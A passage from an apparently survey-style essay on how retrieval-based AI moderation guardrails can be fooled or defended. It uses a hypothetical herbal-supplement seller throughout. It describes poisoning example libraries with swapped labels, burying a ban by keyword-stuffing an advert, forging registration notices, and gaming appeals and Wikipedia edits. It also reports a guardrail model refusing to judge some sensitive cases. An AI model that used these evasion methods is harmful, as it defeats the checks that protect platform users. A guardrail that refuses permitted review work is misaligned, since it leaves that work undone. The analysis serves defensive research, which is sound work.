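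Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3, the model Class-RAG is built on, having "memorized unsafe content" during its safety training. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Class-RAG's own fine-tuning may also have contributed, since it used thousands of prompts from the same dataset with their correct labels.

The 99.49% may also overstate how closely the classifier follows its examples. A classifier that defaulted to "unsafe" whenever the examples were confusing would have scored 100% and 0%, close to the actual result. Repeating the test with random labels would help to distinguish this default from following the labels. The 12.29% is clearer evidence that the classifier follows its examples, because a general bias towards "unsafe" can't explain why harmful prompts were reclassified as safe.

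Whatever the cause, false "unsafe" labels do more damage than false "safe" ones. A competitor trying to get an insulin pen blocked could therefore abuse the library more easily than the herbal seller could. This suits a platform for which missed harm is worse than false alarms. But the weak response to safe examples also makes over-blocking hard to correct, and Chen and colleagues list this weakness as a problem for future work.

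The protection against missed harm is also incomplete. If 12.29% of the imaginary platform's 10,000 harmful adverts a day were reclassified as safe, 1,229 more would run, on top of the 500 it already misses. If every label were swapped, the operator would notice at once that almost all harmless adverts were being blocked, but wrong labels on herbal adverts alone could go unnoticed for much longer.

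The test was harsher than a real attack in one respect, because no realistic attacker could swap every label. If someone planted one false "safe" entry, the prompt would still contain three other examples, probably with correct labels. In other respects the test was easier to withstand. The swapped entries had no explanations and were only as similar to the test prompts as the library allowed, whereas the seller could store a near-copy of his next advert with a persuasive explanation attached. The test prompts also resembled Class-RAG's training data. New entries changed its scores a great deal on less familiar material, so a false "safe" label on a new kind of scam might well work more than 12% of the time.

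### Earlier experiments with altered examples

Before anyone built a moderation system on labelled examples, researchers were testing what models do when the labels are reversed. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow reversed labels that contradicted their training, while small ones mostly kept to what they had learned. GPT-3 models were in between, since reversed labels reduced their accuracy to chance but no lower.

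Training, like size, affects how closely a model follows its examples. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow written requests, had weakened the ability to follow reversed labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels restored that ability on some datasets, even though none of those examples had reversed labels. A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken this tendency, sometimes without intending to.

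A later test, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), found that small models gave the reversed label for about 52% of film reviews, roughly what guessing would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with only two labels.

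Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, asked whether retrieved examples make a model easier or harder to fool than random ones. They gave Llama 2 7B eight examples at a time for six tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They define attack success rate as the share of the model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

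$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{accuracy before attack}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy before attack}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 40%, for instance, counts as 50%. The table gives averages over the six tasks. SBERT and Instructor are dense retrievers. The column for altered items combines three attacks that introduce typos or replace words.

| Examples | Accuracy before attack | ASR, altered item | ASR, reworded examples | ASR, swapped labels | ASR, swapped labels (second version) |
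|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 59% | 24% | 89% | 60% |
| Keyword search | 81% | 55% | 28% | 91% | 53% |
| SBERT | 83% | 55% | 31% | 91% | 55% |
| Instructor | 83% | 54% | 31% | 89% | 56% |

Retrieved examples helped against altered items, by 4.87 points with Instructor. This supports the claim that similar examples make a classifier harder to fool, though the attacks still cut its accuracy by more than half.

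The evidence for the opposite effect is more mixed than Yu and colleagues' summary suggests. They say that altered examples did 1 to 6 points more damage when they were retrieved rather than random. Their averages roughly support this for reworded examples, but plain label swaps did about the same damage either way, and a second kind of label swap did less damage when the examples were retrieved. The clearer finding is that swapped labels cut average accuracy from about 80% to below 10%, whether the examples were retrieved or random.

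Llama 2 7B was not instruction-tuned, however, and label swaps worked less well on models that were. Most guardrails are built on instruction-tuned models, so they may resist label swaps better than these figures suggest. Class-RAG differs in that its fine-tuning trained it to rely on its examples.

Yu and colleagues also used the model's dependence on examples as a defence. They added disguised copies of stored examples, with correct labels, to the library. On one task, the average attack success rate against altered items fell from 74% to 63% with keyword search and from 88% to 59% with SBERT. This worked about as well as training the model on disguised examples, which gave a rate of 60%. But the disguised copies came from the stored examples most similar to the test items, and an operator can't know in advance which items an attacker will disguise.

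### Removing, reordering and changing the rules

A guardrail that applies written rules should stop blocking an item once the rule against it is removed. *LPG* describes a test of this on conversations with a list of rules attached. Without any rules, three guardrails labelled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%, so they were clearly using the list. The researchers then removed only the rules each unsafe conversation violated, which should have changed its verdict to safe.

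They also reordered the rules, which should have changed nothing. The next table shows both results and the accuracy before and after the reordering.

| Guardrail | Verdict changes to safe without the violated rule | Same verdict in every order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
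| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |

DynaGuard's result is the most surprising because its developers trained it to apply rules that the user supplies. If the imaginary platform lifted its ban on unproven health claims, a guardrail like this would still block about two thirds of the adverts that the ban had covered. *LPG* suggests that the specialised training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. Perhaps it learned which kinds of content usually break a rule and stopped checking whether the policy included that rule.

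Such stubbornness gives some protection against an attacker who deletes a rule, but it also defeats the purpose of an editable policy.

The removal figures need some caution. The examples contain 13.8 rules on average and up to 91, so a remaining rule may sometimes cover the same conduct, making "unsafe" a reasonable verdict. Qwen3-4B's 64% may also be based on few cases, because its accuracy and F1 with the full list imply that only about 7% of all its verdicts were correct detections of a violation, compared with about 20% for each of the other two models.

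Reordering matters for retrieval because a retriever usually lists rules by their similarity to the item. A seller who rewords an advert may change the order of the rules in the prompt, and therefore the verdict, even if the same rules are retrieved. GuardReasoner became more accurate when the order changed, so the original order was not always better.

*LPG*'s own guardrail learned from examples with varied, shuffled lists of rules. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on a version in which half the lists were shuffled and some of the violated rules removed. The accuracy of a smaller version of DynaGuard fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. Varied training seems to make guardrails less dependent on the order and wording of the rules.

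*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to images. A medical policy might permit a picture of a naked body in an educational setting, while a family policy forbids it. The benchmark has 265 images, nearly all permitted under some policies and forbidden under others. Its policy shift score credits a model only when it correctly handles such a change of policy for the same image.

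| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly responds when the policy changes. About half of the correct verdicts are "unsafe", so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67% while ignoring the policy. A benchmark that reports only F1 can therefore hide a guardrail's failure to follow its policy.

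PolicyShiftGuard learned from pairs of prompts with the same image. In one prompt, q⁺, the rules forbid the image, and in the other, q⁻, they allow it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m a fixed margin, part of the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-[\,s(q^{+})-s(q^{-})\,]\bigr)$$

The penalty disappears only when the score under the forbidding rules exceeds the other score by at least m. Since the image is the same in both cases, the model can achieve this only by using the rules.

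The policy shift score fell slightly, from 73.8 on familiar kinds of policy to 70.4 on kinds absent from training. Accuracy fell more, from 86.3% to 69.9%. Song and colleagues built both the model and the benchmark, so other benchmarks may show a smaller advantage. Still, the result suggests that developers can train a guardrail to follow changes in policy, though it would presumably follow a forged rule just as readily.

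### When true and false corrections look alike

Suppose the retriever finds a notice that the herbal tablet is now a registered medicine. The regulator may have published it, or the seller may have forged it in the same words. A classifier that receives only the advert x and the notice n computes the same g(x, n) in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. Training cannot change this unless the classifier receives more information.

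Without that information, the best choice depends on how common forgeries are. If q is the probability that such a notice is forged, c_miss the cost of passing a harmful advert and c_block the cost of blocking a harmless one, accepting the notice is better on average when

$$q\,c_{\text{miss}}<(1-q)\,c_{\text{block}}$$

If missing a harmful advert is 20 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the classifier should accept retrieved notices that clear adverts only if fewer than one in 21 is forged.

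The model can also draw on what it learned in training. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how well models use this knowledge when answering questions. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the questions in one collection from memory. Its accuracy fell to 42.0% when each question came with a passage containing a false answer, even though the prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put factual correctness first.

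Smaller models may follow misleading passages even more often. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that when three small models were given a misleading passage and did not abstain, 59.6% of their answers repeated the passage's false claim and only 4.3% were correct.

Jin and colleagues propose adjusting the probability of each next token v according to what the model would answer from the passage alone and from memory alone:

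$$p_{\text{final}}(v)\propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here p_user comes from the ordinary prompt. A positive λ gives more weight to the passage, and a negative λ gives more weight to memory. The system sets λ based on the user's instruction, the confidence of the two answers and how far they disagree.

With false passages, the method raised Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy from 30% to 74% over three benchmarks. With true passages, it lowered the average from 86% to 81% on three others. If errors with true and false passages matter equally, these figures imply that the method improves accuracy overall only when more than about 10% of passages are false. Stronger settings made the model more resistant to false passages but less accurate with true ones.

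The false passages in these tests contradicted facts that the models had often learned in training. The ADMIT attacks showed that this memory gives less protection on subjects that the training covered poorly. It can also lead a model to treat a true correction as an error, because the correction contradicts what used to be true.

A trusted record would be more useful than memory. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models had to correct a wrong total after someone pointed out an error. When they still had the original figures, two models each reached the correct total in all 24 trials, even when they were told the error was in a figure that was right. Without those figures, they never found the correct total, whether the correction they received was true or false. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, but the same principle applies to the registration notice. If the classifier can look up the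 tablet in the medicines register, it no longer has to judge whether the notice sounds genuine.

For other texts, the system could record each one's source and arrival time. A cryptographic signature could confirm that a new library entry came from the moderation team, though not that the team chose the right label. A date recorded by the system could show which version of a rule is current. A date or author's name written in the document proves little, since whoever forges the document can forge those too.

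Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that language models respond to information about sources. They gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory statements about fictional people, places and things, and compared the models' choices with and without a named source. Eleven of the models preferred statements from both government bodies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users.

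The names were invented and the models could not check them, so a forged attribution would presumably have worked as well as a real one. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could also reverse the preference, which would help a seller who plants several copies of the same fake trial. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

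## Does the classifier find and apply the right rule?

A classifier that follows its rules faithfully will still get the herbal advert wrong if the search returns the wrong rule. When the whole policy fits in the prompt, this can't happen. With a policy library, the classifier depends on two steps, finding the rule and applying it, and its chance of a correct verdict combines them:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(F)\,P(\text{correct}\mid F)+\bigl(1-P(F)\bigr)\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }F)$$

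A classifier usually has a substantial chance of reaching the right verdict even when the search fails to retrieve the right rule. For example, it may recognise a dangerous health claim from its training when the prompt contains only rules about discounts. In such cases, an operator who checks only verdicts will not notice that the search failed.

### How a policy search goes wrong

The table shows six failures, using hypothetical versions of the platform's policy.

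| Failure | Effect on the adverts |
|---|---|
| The rule is missing from the library | The search returns rules on discounts, delivery and packaging. The herbal advert breaks none of them, so it passes. |
| A chunk boundary cuts the exemption from the ban | The classifier still blocks the herbal tablet, but it also blocks a registered insulin pen. |
| The search returns an outdated version | Last year's policy let sellers of herbal products appeal to "traditional use". The advert does so, and it passes. |
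| Two policies conflict | The global policy forbids the advert and a national one permits it. Nothing in the prompt shows which takes priority. |
| A similar but inapplicable rule ranks first | A rule on herbal teas, which allows mild wellness claims, shares more words with the advert than the ban does. |
| The classifier misapplies the right rule | The advert mentions a registered trademark, and the classifier treats the tablet as a registered medicine. |

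The classifier lets harmful adverts through when retrieval misses a ban, and blocks harmless ones when it misses an exemption. A platform that considers missed harm worse than false alarms should therefore worry most about missed bans. These are also harder to notice, because an insulin pen maker will complain if its advert is blocked, but someone selling a fake cure won't report that theirs was approved.

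A missing rule is especially hard to detect because top-k retrieval always returns something. In the system's records, "no rule applies" looks the same as "the advert breaks no rule". An operator could send an item to a human when no rule reaches a minimum similarity score, as *CaseLaw* does for stored examples. Such a threshold is probably harder to use with rules, since a broadly worded ban may score low against an advert it plainly covers.

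Similarity also can't show which version of a rule is in force. Two versions that differ by one sentence will get almost the same score, and if the search returns three texts, they may take up two of the three places. The platform can fix this by removing expired versions from the search, though it may still need to keep them elsewhere, for instance to decide an appeal about an advert that ran last year.

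When policies conflict, the classifier must also receive a rule about which takes priority, such as "national policies override the global one". Otherwise the verdict may depend on which policy comes first in the prompt, since *LPG* showed in tests that reordering rules can change verdicts.

### The seller's wording helps to choose the rules

In the simplest design, the advert itself is the search query, so the seller's wording determines which rules the classifier retrieves to judge it.

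Suppose the system uses BM25 keyword search and retrieves the three highest-scoring rules. The ban on unproven health claims scores 6 against the herbal advert, and the rules on discounts, delivery and returns score 1 each. The seller then adds a line offering 20% off, free delivery and 30-day returns. Each added word can raise the score of any rule that contains it, so the three shopping rules might now score 8, 7 and 7. The ban still scores 6 but is now in fourth place, so the classifier no longer receives it.

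Dense search has a similar weakness, because the added line moves the advert's embedding towards the shopping rules. The seller could also replace "cures type 2 diabetes" with "supports healthy blood sugar", which may retrieve a more lenient nutrition rule. He doesn't need to know the policy in detail, only that different wording sometimes gets through. An honest seller could accidentally cause the same retrieval failure, since many adverts mention discounts and delivery.

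All this is inferred from the design rather than measured. In the closest test, Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreaks to evade GuardrailAgent's library, but rules may be easier or harder to evade than stored examples.

An operator can make the search less dependent on the seller's wording. A model could first write a neutral description of the product and its claims for the system to use as the search query. The system could also search separately for each claim, so that a line about delivery doesn't affect which rules it finds for a line about diabetes. The safest choice for the few rules that prevent the worst harm is to include them in every prompt, without any search.

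### Choosing a policy before judging

A guardrail can also learn to choose the policy itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, describe one that judges records of what an AI agent has done. In their example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a database. The agent reads a file of passwords and emails them to an outside address without asking. The guardrail then works as follows:

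1. It reads the record and a list of available policies, each with only a short description of what it covers.
2. It requests the full text of up to five policies. In the example, it requests one, on external messages.
3. It reads the clauses, one of which requires the user's explicit confirmation before credentials leave the organisation.
4. It writes a short explanation and gives the verdict, unsafe.

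The same model therefore reads the entire record, selects the policy and applies it, whereas a similarity search would only compare the record's embedding or keywords with those of each policy. But every policy description has to fit in the model's prompt.

The full library has 30 policies with 358 clauses. For each training record, Jiang and colleagues mixed the applicable policy with policies for unrelated operations and invented decoys, for an average of 28.9 candidates. They shuffled and renumbered the candidates each time, so the model could not learn that "Policy 7" was usually right.

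The model, with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 5,000 worked examples. It then practised on 14,425 more, and the training favoured answers with a high reward:

$$R=0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.3\,R_{\text{policy}}+0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

Each term is 1 for success and 0 for failure. R_policy is 1 if the model requests the applicable policy, however many others it also requests.

Training reduced the share of wrong selections on a validation set from 8.7% to 1.4%, while the average number of policies requested rose from about 1.9 to 3.2. The reward didn't penalize extra requests, so some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies. But three random picks from 29 candidates would include the right policy only about 10% of the time, so this can't explain all of the improvement. The model also chose decoys less than 1% of the time.

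This result is less impressive than it looks because the distractors were either invented decoys or policies for unrelated operations. A policy on sending emails, for example, is easy to distinguish from one on deleting files. The policies are much more alike in the failure shown in the table, where a rule on herbal teas displaces the one on medical claims.

### A larger library helps and hurts

When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of candidate policies from 10 to 50, the accuracy of policy selection fell slightly, from about 99.4% to 97.1%. But average F1 on unsafe records rose from 86.1 with 10 policies to 88.1 with 40, and was 87.9 with 50. Most of the improvement came from two of the six benchmarks, which probably contained situations that the smallest set of policies didn't cover. In this range, missing policies seem to have done more harm than having more policies to choose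 from.

That may not hold for bigger libraries. Wrong selections rose nearly fivefold, from 0.6% to 2.9%, when the library became five times as large. If they kept growing in proportion to library size, the model would choose the wrong policy for about 29% of records when the library held 500 policies. Two sizes are too few to establish this trend, but the increase is a reason to test larger libraries before relying on this method.

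The next table shows average F1 on the six benchmarks.

| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model before training | 58.47 |
| DynaGuard-4B, with the same policies | 76.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without policies | 84.17 |
| RePolicy, trained without policy selection | 85.83 |
| RePolicy, after imitation only | 86.95 |
| RePolicy, without varied libraries in training | 87.47 |
| RePolicy | 88.15 |

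Most of the gain over the original model came from training on relevant examples. Learning to select a policy added only 2.3 points to the average, and varying the libraries added 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received no policies, scored within four points of RePolicy.

The benchmarks may understate the value of choosing the right policy. Their creators assigned labels without reference to this library. Emailing passwords to a stranger is unsafe under almost any policy, so a model can often give the right verdict without reading one. A platform with unusual rules would be a better test. CourtGuard gained much more from its retrieved policy when the labels followed that policy.

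The F1 scores also include AgentHazard, a benchmark with no safe records, so a guardrail that blocked everything would get a perfect score on it. The benchmark supplies 36% of all test records and counts for a sixth of the average.

The validation results better separate choosing a policy from applying it. The trained guardrail gave the right verdict on 89.8% of records and chose the wrong policy for 1.4%. Perfect selection would therefore have raised its accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, leaving at least about 9% of records misjudged. When a small library contains an applicable policy, applying it is harder than finding it. Most of the remaining errors were also of the more dangerous kind. Unsafe records that the guardrail passed made up 6.8% of all records, and safe records that it flagged made up 3.0%.

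Every library in the experiment was supposed to contain an applicable policy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real policies may be missing, overlapping, outdated or spread over several documents, and leave those cases to later work. RePolicy therefore does not show what a guardrail does when two policies conflict or an expired one is still in the library.

### Many rules at once

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested only the second step, applying the rules. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and medical advice. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the guardrail receives one of them in full. It has to list every rule the chatbot broke, on average between five and seven.

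| Level | Rules per policy | What the policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | Independent rules, about half of them on a related subject but irrelevant to what the chatbot did |
| L1 | 28.7 | The same rules, plus exceptions that waive some of them and conditions that make others stricter |
| L2 | 33.0 | Rules of all these kinds, rewritten with invented concepts and terms |

For the herbal advert, an L0 policy would contain the plain ban on unproven health claims. L1 might add an exemption for registered medicines if the advert shows the registration number. L2 might replace "health claim" with an invented term that the policy defines elsewhere, so that a model could not rely on what it already knows about health advertising.

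The measure is the rule matching rate. If G is the set of rules the chatbot broke and P the set the guardrail lists, the answer passes at a threshold τ when

$$\max\bigl(|P\setminus G|,\;|G\setminus P|\bigr)\le\bigl\lfloor(1-\tau)\,|G|\bigr\rfloor$$

The left side is the number of wrongly listed rules or the number of missed ones, whichever is larger. The rate is the average share of answers that pass at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If the chatbot broke six rules and the guardrail misses one, the answer passes at 0.7 and 0.8 only, so it gets half credit. If the guardrail misses two, the answer gets no credit.

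Zhang and colleagues also had some guardrails judge one rule at a time and combined the results into a list. The table gives the rule matching rate for both methods.

| Model | Method | L0 | L1 | L2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| | One rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
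| | One rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Whole policy | 55.7% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| | One rule at a time | 58.3% | 53.4% | 21.9% | 44.5% |

(The averages leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which is probably why some of them differ from the plain mean of the three levels.)

When given the whole policy, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of L0 cases, 35.3% of L1 cases and 12.9% of L2 cases. It also refused to judge 7.9% of all cases, presumably because of their sensitive content, which is a serious fault in a guardrail.

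Despite these figures, GPT-5.5 may still classify most conversations correctly. If a chatbot has broken six rules, a guardrail that finds four of them will still label the conversation unsafe. Finding every broken rule matters more for appeals and audits. It also matters when an item breaks only one rule, because a guardrail that misses that rule will miss the harm.

### Why a single retrieved rule isn't enough

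Judging rules separately more than doubled gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's average, from 23.6% to 52.4%. The largest gain was at L1, from 12.1% to 64.7%. The model can evidently interpret most of the rules but has trouble applying 29 interacting ones in a single pass, which fits OpenAI's advice to keep policies short. GPT-5.5 handled long policies much better and gained little overall from judging rules separately. On the independent rules at L0, it did worse that way.

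The experiment didn't involve retrieval, although the gain seems to favour retrieving single rules over supplying whole policies. The guardrails eventually judged every rule, so there was no search that could miss one. For each rule, they also received the relevant policy context, which the researchers had organised in advance.

A real search would have to find a rule's exceptions as well as the rule itself. In SafePyramid's policies, an exception refers to the rule it changes by number, as in "Rule 16 is waived", so a search that returned only rule 16 would miss the exception. The exception's text may have little in common with the item being classified, so a similarity score is not a reliable way to find it.

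An operator could instead store each rule with links to every rule that modifies it, and always retrieve them together. The classifier could then check an advert against each group separately. This would keep prompts short without losing the exemption for registered medicines. It would also take fewer model calls than checking every rule individually. With 33 rules per policy and a million adverts a day, that would require 33 million calls a day.

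SafePyramid's exceptions and conditions are a limited test of conflicting rules, because the policy explains how they interact. Two documents from different departments may contradict each other without mentioning it. Judging each rule separately would not help there, because the classifier would return two opposite verdicts.

### How models misread a rule

Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes. With the L0 rules that were relevant to the chatbot's behaviour, the most common cause (54% of the sampled cases) was matching words without checking who had said what. For example, one rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. GPT-5.5 reported a violation when the chatbot mentioned that some people might argue this and then rejected the idea. A classifier that made the same mistake would block a diabetes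 charity's advert for stating that no herbal tablet cures diabetes.

The main reason for applying irrelevant rules (58%) was ignoring a qualifying word. For example, one rule banned exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, and GPT-5.5 treated a chatbot's vague suggestion to delete the data after an event as an exact deadline. With exceptions, the most common mistake (43%) was applying one whose conditions the conversation didn't meet. The herbal seller could exploit this by filling his advert with words such as "registered" and "approved".

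More reasoning helped with the harder policies. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, its rule matching rate rose by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 points at L2, but changed little at L0. This supports Na's suggestion that earlier benchmarks may have been too easy for reasoning to make a difference. But with images, Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their 7-billion-parameter guardrail had an F1 of 64.6% when they trained it to reason in writing and 76.9% when they trained it to give only the verdict. Reasoning may help a large model combine many rules but be a poor use of training for a small one, although the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

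The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules each chatbot had broken. Experts checked random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, but no human attempted the whole task, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful human moderator would get.

### Permitted actions that break a rule

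*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies misapplied rules in a setting where the violation is easier to define. Its guardrail checks each action an agent proposes, such as a bank transfer or a database query, before it takes place. The guardrail receives the policy, the user's request and the relevant data. In every violating test case, the agent uses a tool the policy permits but breaks a condition on its use, for example by exceeding a $500 transfer limit, so the guardrail can't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools.

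The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of which contain a violation. The first two rows of the table show how the agent behaved without a guardrail. PolicyGuard-4B is a small model that another team trained to check policy compliance.

| System | Violating episodes let through | Harmless episodes blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 as agent, without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as agent, with the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% |
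| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B as guardrail, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guardrail, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Every system that had the right policy still missed some violations, and the specialised PolicyGuard-4B missed almost a third. Shang and colleagues trained their own guardrail in ten rounds. In each round, another model wrote new requests to get past the guardrail, and the researchers trained it on a balanced mix of violations and permitted actions.

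This training cut the share of violating episodes that got through by more than half, but it doubled the share of harmless ones that the guardrail blocked. It may not have made the model much better at recognising violations. The guardrail chooses one of five levels of response, and only the highest blocks the action. It gave one of the top three levels to 96.7% of violating actions before training and 96.8% afterwards. Training seems mainly to have made it block actions it previously only questioned.

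Ordinary code is sometimes a better tool than a language model for applying a rule. A few lines can compare a transfer with a $500 limit, and Shang and colleagues recommend using such checks where they are complete. Song and colleagues also used code to produce their training labels. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and fixed code then applied the policy to those facts.

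A moderation system could divide the work the same way. For the herbal advert, a model would decide whether the text makes a health claim, a search of the register would show whether the tablet is a registered medicine, and code would combine the answers. The model could still misread the advert, but it could no longer confuse a trademark with a medicine's registration. A policy against "misleading" adverts is much harder to turn into code.

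### Training on changed rules

Song and colleagues' result depended on training with pairs in which a change of policy reverses the verdict. When they removed the part of the training penalty that compares the two versions in each pair, the F1 of their 7-billion-parameter guardrail fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even though it still trained on the additional examples.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in *AdaGuard* to policies of 1 to 100 rules for AI agents. Some of their training pairs change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the agent's actions the same, while others keep the policy and change the actions. The researchers also shuffled and renumbered rules, and added relevant ones that the agent had not broken.

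Their reward gives partial credit for an incomplete list of violated rules. Suppose an advert breaks two rules, one against unproven health claims and one against false discounts. A guardrail that lists both in the right order gets a reward of 1. If it lists only the discount rule, it gets about 0.33, and if it lists only an unrelated rule, it gets −0.5. With an ordinary safe-or-unsafe reward, all three answers would count as equally correct.

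The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard gave the right verdict, violation or none, on 89.3% of the researchers' own test cases, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers created, DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 71.8%. Each guardrail did better on policies like those it had trained on, so a platform whose policies resemble neither collection can't use these scores to choose between them. It would have to write its own test pairs, such as the herbal advert with and without the ban on unproven health claims, and count how often each guardrail changes its verdict.

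## Can false documents be kept out, filtered or outvoted?

A guardrail that has learned to follow policy changes will follow forged ones too, so the platform also needs a defence against false texts. It can restrict who adds texts to the corpus, remove suspicious texts after retrieval, or limit how much any single text can influence the verdict. Researchers have tested filtering and voting mainly on question answering, and they rarely measure how many genuine corrections a defence blocks along with false ones.

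### Who can write to the corpus

Only the platform's moderators can add entries to a private library, so the herbal seller would have to steal a moderator's account, bribe somebody or benefit from an honest mistake. Moderators can bring in outside text without noticing its faults, as happened when GuardrailAgent filled its library from public jailbreak datasets. If a second moderator has to approve each entry, one stolen account is no longer enough to change verdicts, but new examples that could have taken effect within minutes are delayed.

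Outsiders can indirectly add false entries to a library that draws on user reports or appeals. Suppose the platform labels every advert that wins an appeal "safe" and adds it to the library, and its reviewers wrongly accept 2% of the appeals they should reject. A seller who appeals against 50 correctly blocked adverts then has a 64% chance of getting at least one into the library (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A competitor could likewise mass-report adverts for insulin pens, hoping that some become "unsafe" examples. The platform can limit how many entries come from one account, or have a moderator label each advert afresh, but both measures also slow down the honest users who are first to notice a new scam.

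Public sources are the easiest for attackers to reach. Wu and colleagues cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) on the danger that attackers will edit sources such as Wikipedia. If a classifier searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, an attacker can insert false text into a page just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the stored copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later.

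Reading the live page instead shortens the exposure to a false edit, but the seller can edit the page and submit his advert immediately afterwards. A platform could accept only text that has been unchanged for a week, but it would then receive genuine corrections a week late. It could also restrict its searches to a list of trusted sites. That would exclude a fake trial on the seller's own website, but the trusted sites may have nothing about a tablet that went on sale last month.

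Bad retrieved text has already reached working products. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, cite a single source for a case in which ChatGPT retrieved compromised code from GitHub and somebody lost about $2,500. In a better-known case, Google's AI search recommended putting glue on pizza. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, attribute that to unreliable web pages, which makes it an example of noise rather than poisoning. Both cases involve systems that answer questions or write code, so they provide little evidence of how often people try to influence automated ad review or security scanning.

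A record of where each text came from helps after an attack as well as before one. If the platform discovers that a moderator's account was stolen, it can remove everything the account added. It also needs a record of which texts the classifier read for each verdict, because a planted text can affect items the attacker did not target. When Wu and colleagues planted passages on 100 health claims and made them easy to find for related searches, 26% of the claims were affected by passages written for other claims.

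The companies that make language models could in principle stop them from writing the false text, but in the ADMIT experiments eight of nine models never refused to write a misleading passage. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 6.5% to 23% of the time, most often on health claims.

### Text that reads unnaturally

If a false text gets into the corpus and the search returns it, a filter can still remove it before the classifier reads it. One common filter looks for unnatural wording. A language model estimates how likely each word of a text is, given the words before it, and the filter averages the results:

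$$f(R)=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i}\log p(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here R is the text, |R| its length and r_i its i-th word. Perplexity is strictly the exponential of this average, but both measures rank texts in the same order. A high value means that the model assigned low probability to the words, as it would to a string of random characters.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found this check too crude. When PoisonedRAG planted the texts, it caught only 41% to 63% of them and wrongly flagged 30% to 70% of the genuine ones. Their own system, RAGuard, refines it as follows:

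1. It retrieves 15 texts instead of the usual five, so that planted ones are less likely to dominate.
2. It splits each text in half and calculates f for both halves. It discards the text if the halves differ unusually or if either half reads very unnaturally, compared with 1,000 random texts from the corpus.
3. It discards texts that are suspiciously similar to the question, since attackers often imitate the question to rank highly.
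4. It passes the five best remaining texts to the model.

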